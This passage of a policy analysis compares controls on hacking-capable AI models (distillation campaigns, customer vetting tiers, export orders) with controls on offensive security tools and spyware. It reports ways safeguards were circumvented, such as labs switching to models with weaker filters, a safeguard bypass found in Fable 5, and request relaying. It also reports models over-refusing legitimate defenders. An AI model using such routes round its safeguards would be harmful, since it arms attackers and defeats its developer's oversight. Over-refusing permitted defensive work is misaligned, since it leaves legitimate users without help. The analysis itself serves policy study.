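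In that February announcement, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fake accounts. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had collected nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic's figure for Alibaba was 151 million, for a slightly later period. Alibaba may have sped up over the summer, or Anthropic may have traced more of the traffic to it.

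The September report covers seven companies and gives these totals for five of them. The daily averages are simple divisions.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
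| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, although its total was smaller. The shorter periods may have been unusually busy, so the averages are only a rough guide.

At its peak, Alibaba was sending nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, about 850 per account. An ordinary company's software could easily send that many from one account, so Anthropic looks for similar requests arriving from hundreds of accounts at once. It closed one set of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another set.

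All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports the US chip export controls that it says the copying undermines. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The three companies accused in February had not responded either when TechInformed reported on the claims. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had got round its restrictions and harvested its models' answers.

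The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much better the copies became. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities, including in hacking, even when the exchanges barely cover those subjects. If that finding is right, a filter that blocks hacking requests only partly protects against copying, because the copier can learn from answers about ordinary programming. The original model's safeguards also do not carry over to the copy.

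Filters did disrupt one attempt. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu built hacking puzzles from public records of software flaws and tried to get Fable to solve them, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu gave up on using it. Zhipu then collected answers from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Fable's filters therefore displaced the work to other models, including an older one from the same owner. A developer that puts strong filters on its newest model should also check what its older models will still do.

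Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which suggests that limiting access to a small list of users offers some protection. But anyone can ask Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model, about subjects its filters allow. Someone copying Fable 5 probably couldn't get Mythos's exploits, but could still collect some of the general reasoning that makes Mythos good at writing them.

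Closing the accounts stops further copying, but the copier keeps the answers and any model already trained on them. Sometimes there is no account to close, as when SenseTime, another company in the September report, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes stolen records less useful for training, and can demand proof of identity from suspicious accounts.

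Copying a model through its outputs causes a permanent but incomplete loss. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, whereas a copier gets only part of it and has to return for the next version. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Weights for approved researchers

Meta lost control of its language model LLaMA in a week by giving approved researchers the weights. On 24 February 2023 it offered the model to researchers at universities, government agencies and other organisations, who had to apply and accept a non-commercial licence. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that someone posted the model on the forum 4chan on 3 March. It was posted as a torrent, which means that people who download the file also pass it on to others,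 so there is no central copy to delete.

People soon put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The model came in four sizes, and some forum members said they were already running it on their own machines. Unlike the criminals who cracked Cobalt Strike, they had no licence check to remove.

In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta about the leak. They thought Meta's vetting had been minimal. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Hawley's office, quotes their complaint that anyone in the world could now use the model "without monitoring or oversight". Stricter vetting would have reduced the number of people who could leak the file, but a single person with access could still have leaked it. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company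 Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models.

The LLaMA leak was permanent because Meta had no control over copies that people had already downloaded. LLaMA was a research model with no special hacking ability, so the episode is a poor guide to the harm a leaked Mythos might do, but it better indicates how soon a restricted model may leak. A developer that let even a few trusted companies run such a model on their own machines would be relying on the least careful of them to keep it from leaking.

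## Vetting customers

Meta's vetting of LLaMA applicants failed within a week. Sellers of offensive security tools have been vetting customers for much longer, and they expect criminals to apply. Some criminals have still got past their checks, but doing so took money and time.

### How sellers screen buyers

Fortra screens every order and trial request for Cobalt Strike. Its staff look for signs that an applicant is hiding something and check foreign applicants against US government lists of people and organisations that American companies may not supply. They then judge how risky the sale is, partly by where the applicant is and whether they have a plausible use for the tool. Some customers also have to sign a statement of what they may do with it. Fortra reports all its foreign sales and trials to the US government.

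Asking what the tool is for has caught at least one impostor, according to Cobalt Strike's developer on the Cobalt Strike blog. The company received a trial request that appeared to come from a detective in a small-town police department, sent from an address on the department's real .gov domain. The address began with "biz350", which the company took for a shared purchasing account. The company had no concerns about the department's identity or location, but it refused because it couldn't see why a small police force would need Cobalt Strike. A few days later it received a reply in very odd English from a sender named "Minolta Copier". The biz350 is a model of office copier, and somebody had apparently hacked the department's, so the company phoned the police to tell them.

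An identity check alone would have approved this request, because the police department was real and so was its email address.

MDSec's *Nighthawk* describes the stricter rules that the British company applies to its own attack tool. MDSec assumes that criminals will set up shell companies, so it asks each applicant who ultimately owns the business, where the users are and what they plan to do. It sells at least three seats at a time, which rules out individuals and one-person testing firms. Most prospective buyers get a two-hour online demonstration, which also lets MDSec's staff meet them. The few who insist on trying the tool must do so in MDSec's isolated lab. Approved customers download it through personal accounts with a second login step, so MDSec knows who downloaded each copy.

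MDSec has refused many more buyers than it has accepted. It sells only to buyers in countries covered by its existing export licences, so the number of refusals doesn't mean that most applicants were criminals.

Criminals also used to download and crack the trial version of Cobalt Strike. Fortra now offers the trial in a "secure sandbox environment" to people who pass vetting, according to *Request a Trial of Cobalt Strike* from Core Security, a Fortra brand.

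### What Conti paid for a valid copy

In February 2022 a Ukrainian researcher leaked almost two years of internal chats from the Conti ransomware group. Drawing on these chats, Krebs on Security (2022) reports that Conti spent $60,000 and several months in 2021 getting a valid Cobalt Strike licence. About half the money seems to have paid for the licence, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it on Conti's behalf.

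Vetting therefore roughly doubled the price for Conti. A smaller gang might have given up, but Conti could easily afford it. Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, estimated that the group took in at least $180 million that year, about 3,000 times what it spent on the purchase.

Hu (2022), in *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, argues that Cobalt Strike is expensive on the dark web because its customers are vetted, and gives Conti's purchase as the example. This is probably true of valid copies. But Conti is only one buyer, and criminals could already get cracked copies in 2021. Intruders used a cracked copy that May before setting off Conti's ransomware in Ireland's health service. Conti must have wanted something a cracked copy lacked, perhaps the official updates. Its purchase is good evidence that vetting raised the price of a valid licence, but it doesn't show that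 attacks became more expensive.

The company that bought the licence for Conti was harder for a seller to detect than an invented company would be, because it was a real business and a check of its registration or ownership would have found nothing wrong.

Conti was less successful when it used an invented company to try to buy security software from Sophos, which it wanted so it could test whether its malware would get past it. According to Jones, in *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers*, Conti signed up for a free trial and then, on 27 May 2020, tried to buy the full product as DocSoft, a fictitious business in Kyiv. Sophos found the account suspicious and asked for a video call before the sale, and Conti abandoned the purchase. A video call is probably a weaker check now that software can fake a face live, but it required almost no effort from Sophos.

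Sophos deliberately leaves its free trials open. Jones explains that blocking suspicious users would also shut out honest ones, and that criminals who test malware on a trial give Sophos information about that malware. A company selling downloadable attack tools doesn't get this benefit, because criminals can use the tools without the company observing them.

### Front companies and Brute Ratel

Former members of Conti, which broke up in 2022, were reportedly behind the sham American firms that obtained Brute Ratel licences. Vitali Kremez of the security company AdvIntel made this claim in a report by the news site BleepingComputer, which SC Magazine's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers* summarises. Kremez seems to be the only source for the link to Conti, since Thomas mentions the sham firms but not who ran them.

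Nayak, the tool's developer, blamed an aggrieved employee of a customer for leaking a licence that was used in attacks. That account and the one involving a fake company could both be true, of different licences. Better screening might have exposed a fake company, but even with it Nayak could hardly have predicted which employee of a real customer would leak the tool.

Nayak could revoke a licence in either case until somebody cracked the product, but he probably depended on security companies to find the misuse in an attack and tell him.

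### NSO Group and the customer who passes every check

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware called Pegasus, which takes over a phone and lets the operator read its messages or switch on its microphone. Israel's defence ministry has to approve NSO's exports. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, for investigating terrorism and serious crime, so its customers don't need to lie about who they are.

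In October 2021 the High Court in London published its finding that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, had used Pegasus to hack or try to hack six phones. They belonged to his former wife, Princess Haya, two of her lawyers and three of her staff. The sheikh and the princess were then in court over their children. The judge made the finding on the balance of probabilities, the usual civil standard. The sheikh denied the allegations.

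NSO heard of the hacking in August 2020 and warned one of the lawyers through Cherie Blair, a British barrister advising the company. According to the princess's lawyers, NSO later ended its contract with the United Arab Emirates. Ending the contract could stop further misuse, but it couldn't recover anything the operators had already copied from the phones.

More thorough identity checks would not have helped, because the customer was the government it said it was. NSO would have needed to refuse the sale because of what that government might do, or to monitor how it used Pegasus. A seller has a financial reason not to refuse.

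### Why AI companies vet people

Vetting customers is useful even to a developer that hosts its model and can refuse individual requests. A filter often can't tell whether a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" comes from a defender or an attacker, and knowing who is asking makes it easier to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI gave this reasoning in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched its vetting programme that February.

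The filters were also annoying defenders, the people they were meant to protect. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the leading models were frequently refusing requests from many defenders.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic's programme had a single level of access and covered only the company's Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed these terms in early December.

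| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks | Organisations | 25 | None |

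In April only about 40 organisations could use a Mythos model. An independent researcher with a paid plan can now apply for Defense Access by submitting a passport or similar document, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic sets the model's filters according to the customer's access tier, and allows exploit development only in the upper two tiers. It forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and causing physical damage.

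Applicants for Red Team Access have to prove that they do security testing. An established testing firm needs one recognised credential in its own name, such as accreditation under Britain's CHECK scheme. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, advertise its services publicly and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also supply a recent test report, a work contract or a client reference. Anthropic wants evidence it can check for itself, such as an entry in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

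These rules should slow down anyone who sets up a fake company, because they would have to wait a year and either recruit two certified testers or steal the identities of real ones. The rules would do less against a real testing firm that secretly worked for criminals.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. The applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't qualify an applicant by itself, since most operators only need to defend their grids. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier without a new review for the current models.

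An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave five grounds on which the company might refuse an organisation:

- its main business is not defensive
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does
- the laws or conditions where it operates make it likely that somebody will divert the access, or force the organisation to hand it over
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers
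- it doesn't meet the requirements of the tier it wants

The fourth ground comes closest to NSO's problem. Anthropic says it takes "a more cautious approach" to such applicants, which leaves it free to accept them, and government teams can still apply for Red Team Access. The December edition no longer lists the five grounds. Anthropic may well still apply them, but a refused applicant now has less information about the possible reasons.

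### Keeping an approved account in the right hands

Vetting happens once, but somebody else can use the account afterwards, as outsiders did when they reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's login. Anthropic therefore sets security rules for each tier. Defense Access requires a second login step and API keys that customers replace at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the login must also resist phishing, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys. Organisations with Red Team Access must use company accounts and devices, control what leaves their networks, and run background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on every device.

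The ShinyHunters criminals had a stolen key for three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that time short, but it would not have stopped their intrusion, which took three hours.

Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself. In its developer console, a workspace stays switched off until its login settings comply. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access. For other rules, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on the organisation's assurance that it complies.

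By default, approval covers only the customer's own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude in security work for its clients needs separate approval for each service, and its clients may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let outsiders prompt the model. It can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

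### OpenAI's Daybreak

In August 2026, OpenAI split its programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red is for advanced testing and vulnerability research, and gives access to models trained specially for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models answered high-risk requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, answered 1.5 per cent of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red, answered 95.0 per cent. Blue switches off the filters around the model, but the model's training still makes it refuse. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model to accept such requests. The test doesn't show whether the answers worked.

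By 30 November, OpenAI was offering approved customers fewer refusals. Some safeguards stay on even with Red.

| Models | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
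| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A defender with only Blue access gets nothing extra from the newest models. To analyse malware with fewer refusals, they have to use an older model or seek approval for attack work they might not do. Anthropic's lowest tier, by contrast, includes its newest Mythos model.

In August, OpenAI said that approved individuals and organisations could use both tiers. By the end of November, it accepted only organisations for the Red tier, though a few individuals still had access as exceptions.

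Access to Red does not include GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval. OpenAI first checks the organisation's security arrangements. It then accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, so a stolen API key won't work from any other address.

OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from reselling their access, relaying other people's requests or building the models into a product for outsiders. Storm-2139 ran such a relay with stolen Microsoft keys, and an approved customer could run one with its own keys. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme that firms can apply to if they want to serve clients. Approved partners can use the models in security products and services.

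OpenAI has also tightened its login rules for individuals. *Advanced Account Security* required stronger protection from 1 June for those with access to its most permissive cyber models, and since 1 September every individual in Daybreak has needed a hardware security key. SecurityBrief explains that the login secret stays on the key, so a thief can't copy it remotely as they could a password. An approved person can still log in and let someone else use the account.

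### What a good vetting process lets through

Neither company's programme page gives figures for how many people apply, how many applicants are malicious or how many malicious applicants are accepted. An invented example can still show why the same vetting protects a hosted model much better than a downloadable tool.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1 per cent of them, or 100, are malicious. If vetting catches 95 per cent of those, it admits five.

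Any customer who downloads a tool can post a copy for everyone else, so the seller has to keep out every malicious applicant. Suppose 100 malicious applicants each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing vetting. On average five would pass, and the chance that at least one does is 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Even if vetting caught 99 per cent of them, that chance would still be 63 per cent. The seller would have to catch about 99.3 per cent to have an even chance of keeping them all out.

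Suppose each admission to a hosted service gives one user access until the developer revokes it. If revocation takes 30 days on average, the five impostors get 150 days of use in total. Revoking access after three days would cut this to 15 days. If revocation still took 30 days, the developer would have to catch 99.5 per cent of malicious applicants to get the same result through vetting alone. Faster revocation may well be easier.

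Approving one customer can also give several people access. Red Team Access covers up to 75 people per company, so five sham companies could in principle bring in 375. Someone could relay requests for many others through a single account. Impostors who lose access still keep the answers they saved, which can be valuable. For example, OpenAI described in its August announcement how GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine.

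Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, which is fair to an honest person who sent the wrong document. But if the 95 malicious applicants whom vetting caught all reapplied, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of approval, almost five more would get in on average. A developer can prevent much of this by recording why it refused someone and treating their next application with more suspicion.

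The other 9,900 applicants in the example are honest. If vetting wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, that is 495 people, or 99 for every impostor admitted. These 495 make up 84 per cent of everyone refused, so a refusal is poor evidence that an applicant is malicious.

Stricter vetting would probably refuse more honest applicants. Suppose the developer demands more evidence and catches 99 per cent of impostors instead of 95, but wrongly refuses 15 per cent of honest applicants. It now admits one impostor instead of five, but turns away 1,485 honest people instead of 495. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an impostor can do and how well a refused defender can manage without the model. Stricter vetting makes more sense for Red Team Access than for Defense Access, and Anthropic does ask for much more evidence at the higher tier.

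In *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, from July 2026, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants incorrectly, and offered a form for appeals. Refused applicants can still use the public models to review code and patch known flaws. Slow approval is also a problem for firms with a test to carry out. In December, decisions on Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

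### Who decides which defenders to serve

Vetting gives a few companies power over their customers' ability to defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that security vendors were rushing to get the strongest models into their products. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets developers make money from these models while keeping the most dangerous abilities away from the public.

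OpenAI has replied that it wants to serve as many defenders as it can. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, published in April, quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. At the time, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic had admitted only about 40 organisations.

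But OpenAI still chooses which applicants to accept. One factor it considers is "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a large security vendor can demonstrate much more easily than a town council. OpenAI has also made its most capable tier harder to enter since August.

Anthropic says it has to widen access gradually. When it expanded Project Glasswing in June, it said that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of such a model, and that it would admit many more organisations through the Cyber Verification Program. In August it repeated that it wanted to reach as many defenders as it safely could. It has largely kept its promise, since individuals can now apply to use Mythos for defensive work.

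The objection still has force because both companies sell their own security products. A vendor that competes with Claude Security may need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos, and if Anthropic refuses, the vendor can only ask Anthropic again. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has refused a rival for commercial reasons, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had. Publishing the number of applications and refusals at each tier would help, as would letting someone outside the company hear appeals.

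Sellers of hacking tools have faced similar complaints on a smaller scale. People publicly criticised MDSec for its three-seat minimum, which excluded even honest independent testers. Those testers could use Metasploit or buy from someone else. A defender refused by both Anthropic and OpenAI can use an open-weight model, but it will be some months behind the best models.

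## Requiring an export licence

Under export controls, a government rather than the seller decides which foreign customers the seller may serve. An export licence is official permission to send a controlled item abroad. The seller checks whether its product is on a control list, and then whether the rules require a licence for the destination country, buyer and intended use. If they do, the seller applies for one, and officials can refuse or set conditions. Sellers of hacking tools, including MDSec and Fortra, already work under export rules.

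Under American rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. This is called a "deemed export".

### Intrusion software and the first American draft

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. It can't enforce the lists, so each member writes its own rules and grants its own licences. In December 2013, after researchers had found governments using European spyware against dissidents, the members added items connected with "intrusion software" to the lists.

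Intrusion software is software designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. It must also take or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. Most exploits and implants fit this definition. The Wassenaar Arrangement's members controlled the export of products that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and of the technology for developing it, but not of intrusion software itself. With Cobalt Strike, this is roughly the difference between the program that builds Beacons and sends them orders, and Beacon itself. Tools that anyone could download, such as Metasploit, were exempt.

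In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published a draft rule to put the amendment into American law. Sellers would have needed a licence to export to any country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for products that supported zero-day exploits.

Security researchers objected most to the control on technology. To persuade a software maker that a flaw is serious, a researcher often has to explain how to exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. An American who found a flaw in a German company's program might have needed a licence to report it. Companies with security staff in several countries might have needed licences for their own internal messages, and Google said it could need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands. A team responding to an attack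 can't wait weeks for each licence, although a spyware company with a few dozen customers can.

Some evidence suggested that the fears were reasonable. In September 2015 HP withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, because it was difficult to comply with the Wassenaar rules there.

The bureau received more than 250 comments and never finalized the draft. The United States went back to the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. New American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original amendment. They let firms send these tools to most countries without applying for a licence. Firms still need one for most sales to governments in a group of countries that includes China and the United Arab Emirates, and for any sale where they have reason to know the buyer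 will break into systems without permission. The final rule depends much more on who is buying a product and why than the 2015 draft did, which depended mainly on what the product could do.

### What controls did to spyware companies

An export licence restricts sales only as much as the government granting it chooses. NSO needed Israeli approval to export its Pegasus spyware, but agents of Dubai's ruler were still able to use it.

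European authorities have used export law against at least two spyware companies. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after leaked files showed which governments it supplied. A new owner later turned the company into Memento Labs, and in 2025 Kaspersky found Memento's spyware in use. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. The group had already become insolvent during the investigation, so it is probably the clearest case of export law helping to close a spyware company.

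The United States used a different measure against NSO in November 2021, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The listing cut NSO off from American technology and frightened its lenders, but it did not stop anyone from buying Pegasus. Within weeks the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. In August 2022 NSO cut about 100 of its 700 jobs, and its chief executive stepped down.

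The listing was only one cause of NSO's troubles. That same month, Apple sued the company and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy such tools from 102 to 37. NSO nevertheless kept operating. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used a new exploit to install Pegasus on the phone of an employee of a Washington organisation. American investors bought NSO in 2025.

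Financial sanctions had a similarly temporary effect on Intellexa, which makes rival spyware called Predator. After the US Treasury imposed them in March 2024, Recorded Future saw Predator's activity fall but found new servers for it later that year. News coverage had also exposed the old servers, so Intellexa's customers had another reason to abandon them.

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to get governments and companies to agree on limits for commercial hacking tools. In April 2025, more than 20 governments backed a code of practice that covers export licensing, the vetting of sellers and governments' own use of spyware. The code is voluntary, and Israel was not among the first to sign. No one seems to have measured its effect, which would be hard to do because spyware companies don't publish their sales.

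### The order against Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Three days later it had to withdraw both. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a letter from the Commerce Department reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

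The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code exploiting one. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared the models could be diverted to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible concern about one group linked to China, but cites only anonymous sources.

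Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because it could not sort users by nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in America. Many requests reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a sales platform or an automated agent may pass on requests from foreign staff.

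Accounts differ on whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the weakness narrow. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Some observers took the order as punishment. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to control comparable models from other companies. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that if you keep describing your product as a munition, "eventually a government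 takes you at your word".

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order that weekend. By 16 June the letter had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order.

The department eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, which also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

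In return, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane objects that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave no right of appeal. The firm had a client in the dispute, but the complaint seems fair, since Anthropic can't easily plan for a rule with no stated threshold.

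Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption to honest users continued after the order ended.

Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As a result, no court decided whether the order was lawful.

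### Is using a hosted model an export?

When somebody in Paris types a question to Fable, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The order is valid only if that person's use of the model still counts as an export.

For years, official advice had been the opposite. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about customers' nationality. The bureau made an exception for providers who knew that their service would directly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) gave a similar answer about programs that customers use online without downloading them. It found "no export of software", but added that there "may be export of technology", which gives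 the department some room to argue.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might require an export licence for access to Fable. Users never see the model's weights or source code, so on an ordinary reading Anthropic has not released any technology to them. The department could reply that distillation lets a foreign company extract much of a model's ability from its answers, as Anthropic itself has complained. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source, as somebody seems to have done with Cobalt Strike 4.0 in 2020. If that risk does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make every conversation with a model one.

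Rozenshtein raises a more promising theory, that the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. American rules define technology partly as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This would justify controlling some answers, but most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with hacking. The department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate hacking requests from the rest.

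The order was also much wider than the danger Lutnick described. One of the two legal powers he relied on concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using this power to require a licence for every foreigner. The department often imposes licence requirements by private letter to a company, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters have usually covered sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers.

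Congress has considered giving the department clearer authority. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the department regulate remote use of controlled items, and would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through the cloud, but its wording is broader. The Senate had not voted on it by late July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law.

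Export law fits model weights much better. Sending weights abroad transfers the technology itself, and letting a foreign employee handle them probably does too. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Reddie notes that such controls have so far not covered open-weight models, because nobody can contain a file after it is published. Under the June order's reasoning, a developer could need a licence to host a dangerous model behind filters but not to publish its weights.

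### Who lost access, and who didn't need it

There is no public evidence that a foreign intelligence service was using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June, so nobody can show that the order stopped one. The order did stop honest customers from using them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the open letter, told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

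According to Techzine, some of Anthropic's closest partners, the members of Project Glasswing, could still use the older Mythos Preview, which the order had not named. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, confirmed that it had kept its access. Europe's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to join the project, but Anthropic told it that access was no longer possible. The order therefore shut out allied defenders as well as the foreign spies it was aimed at.

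The spies probably had alternatives. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws as Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, however, and its tests covered only the flaws in the report. A persistent attacker might have got more out of the same technique. But the department left the other models on sale, so the order could do little about the abilities Amazon had demonstrated.

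The order's best result may have been the new filter. Anthropic says it moved quickly to block the technique, and government testers agreed that the company's safeguards were extremely strong. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act before the order, the department deserves some credit for the filter, though it could perhaps have got the same result by setting a deadline.

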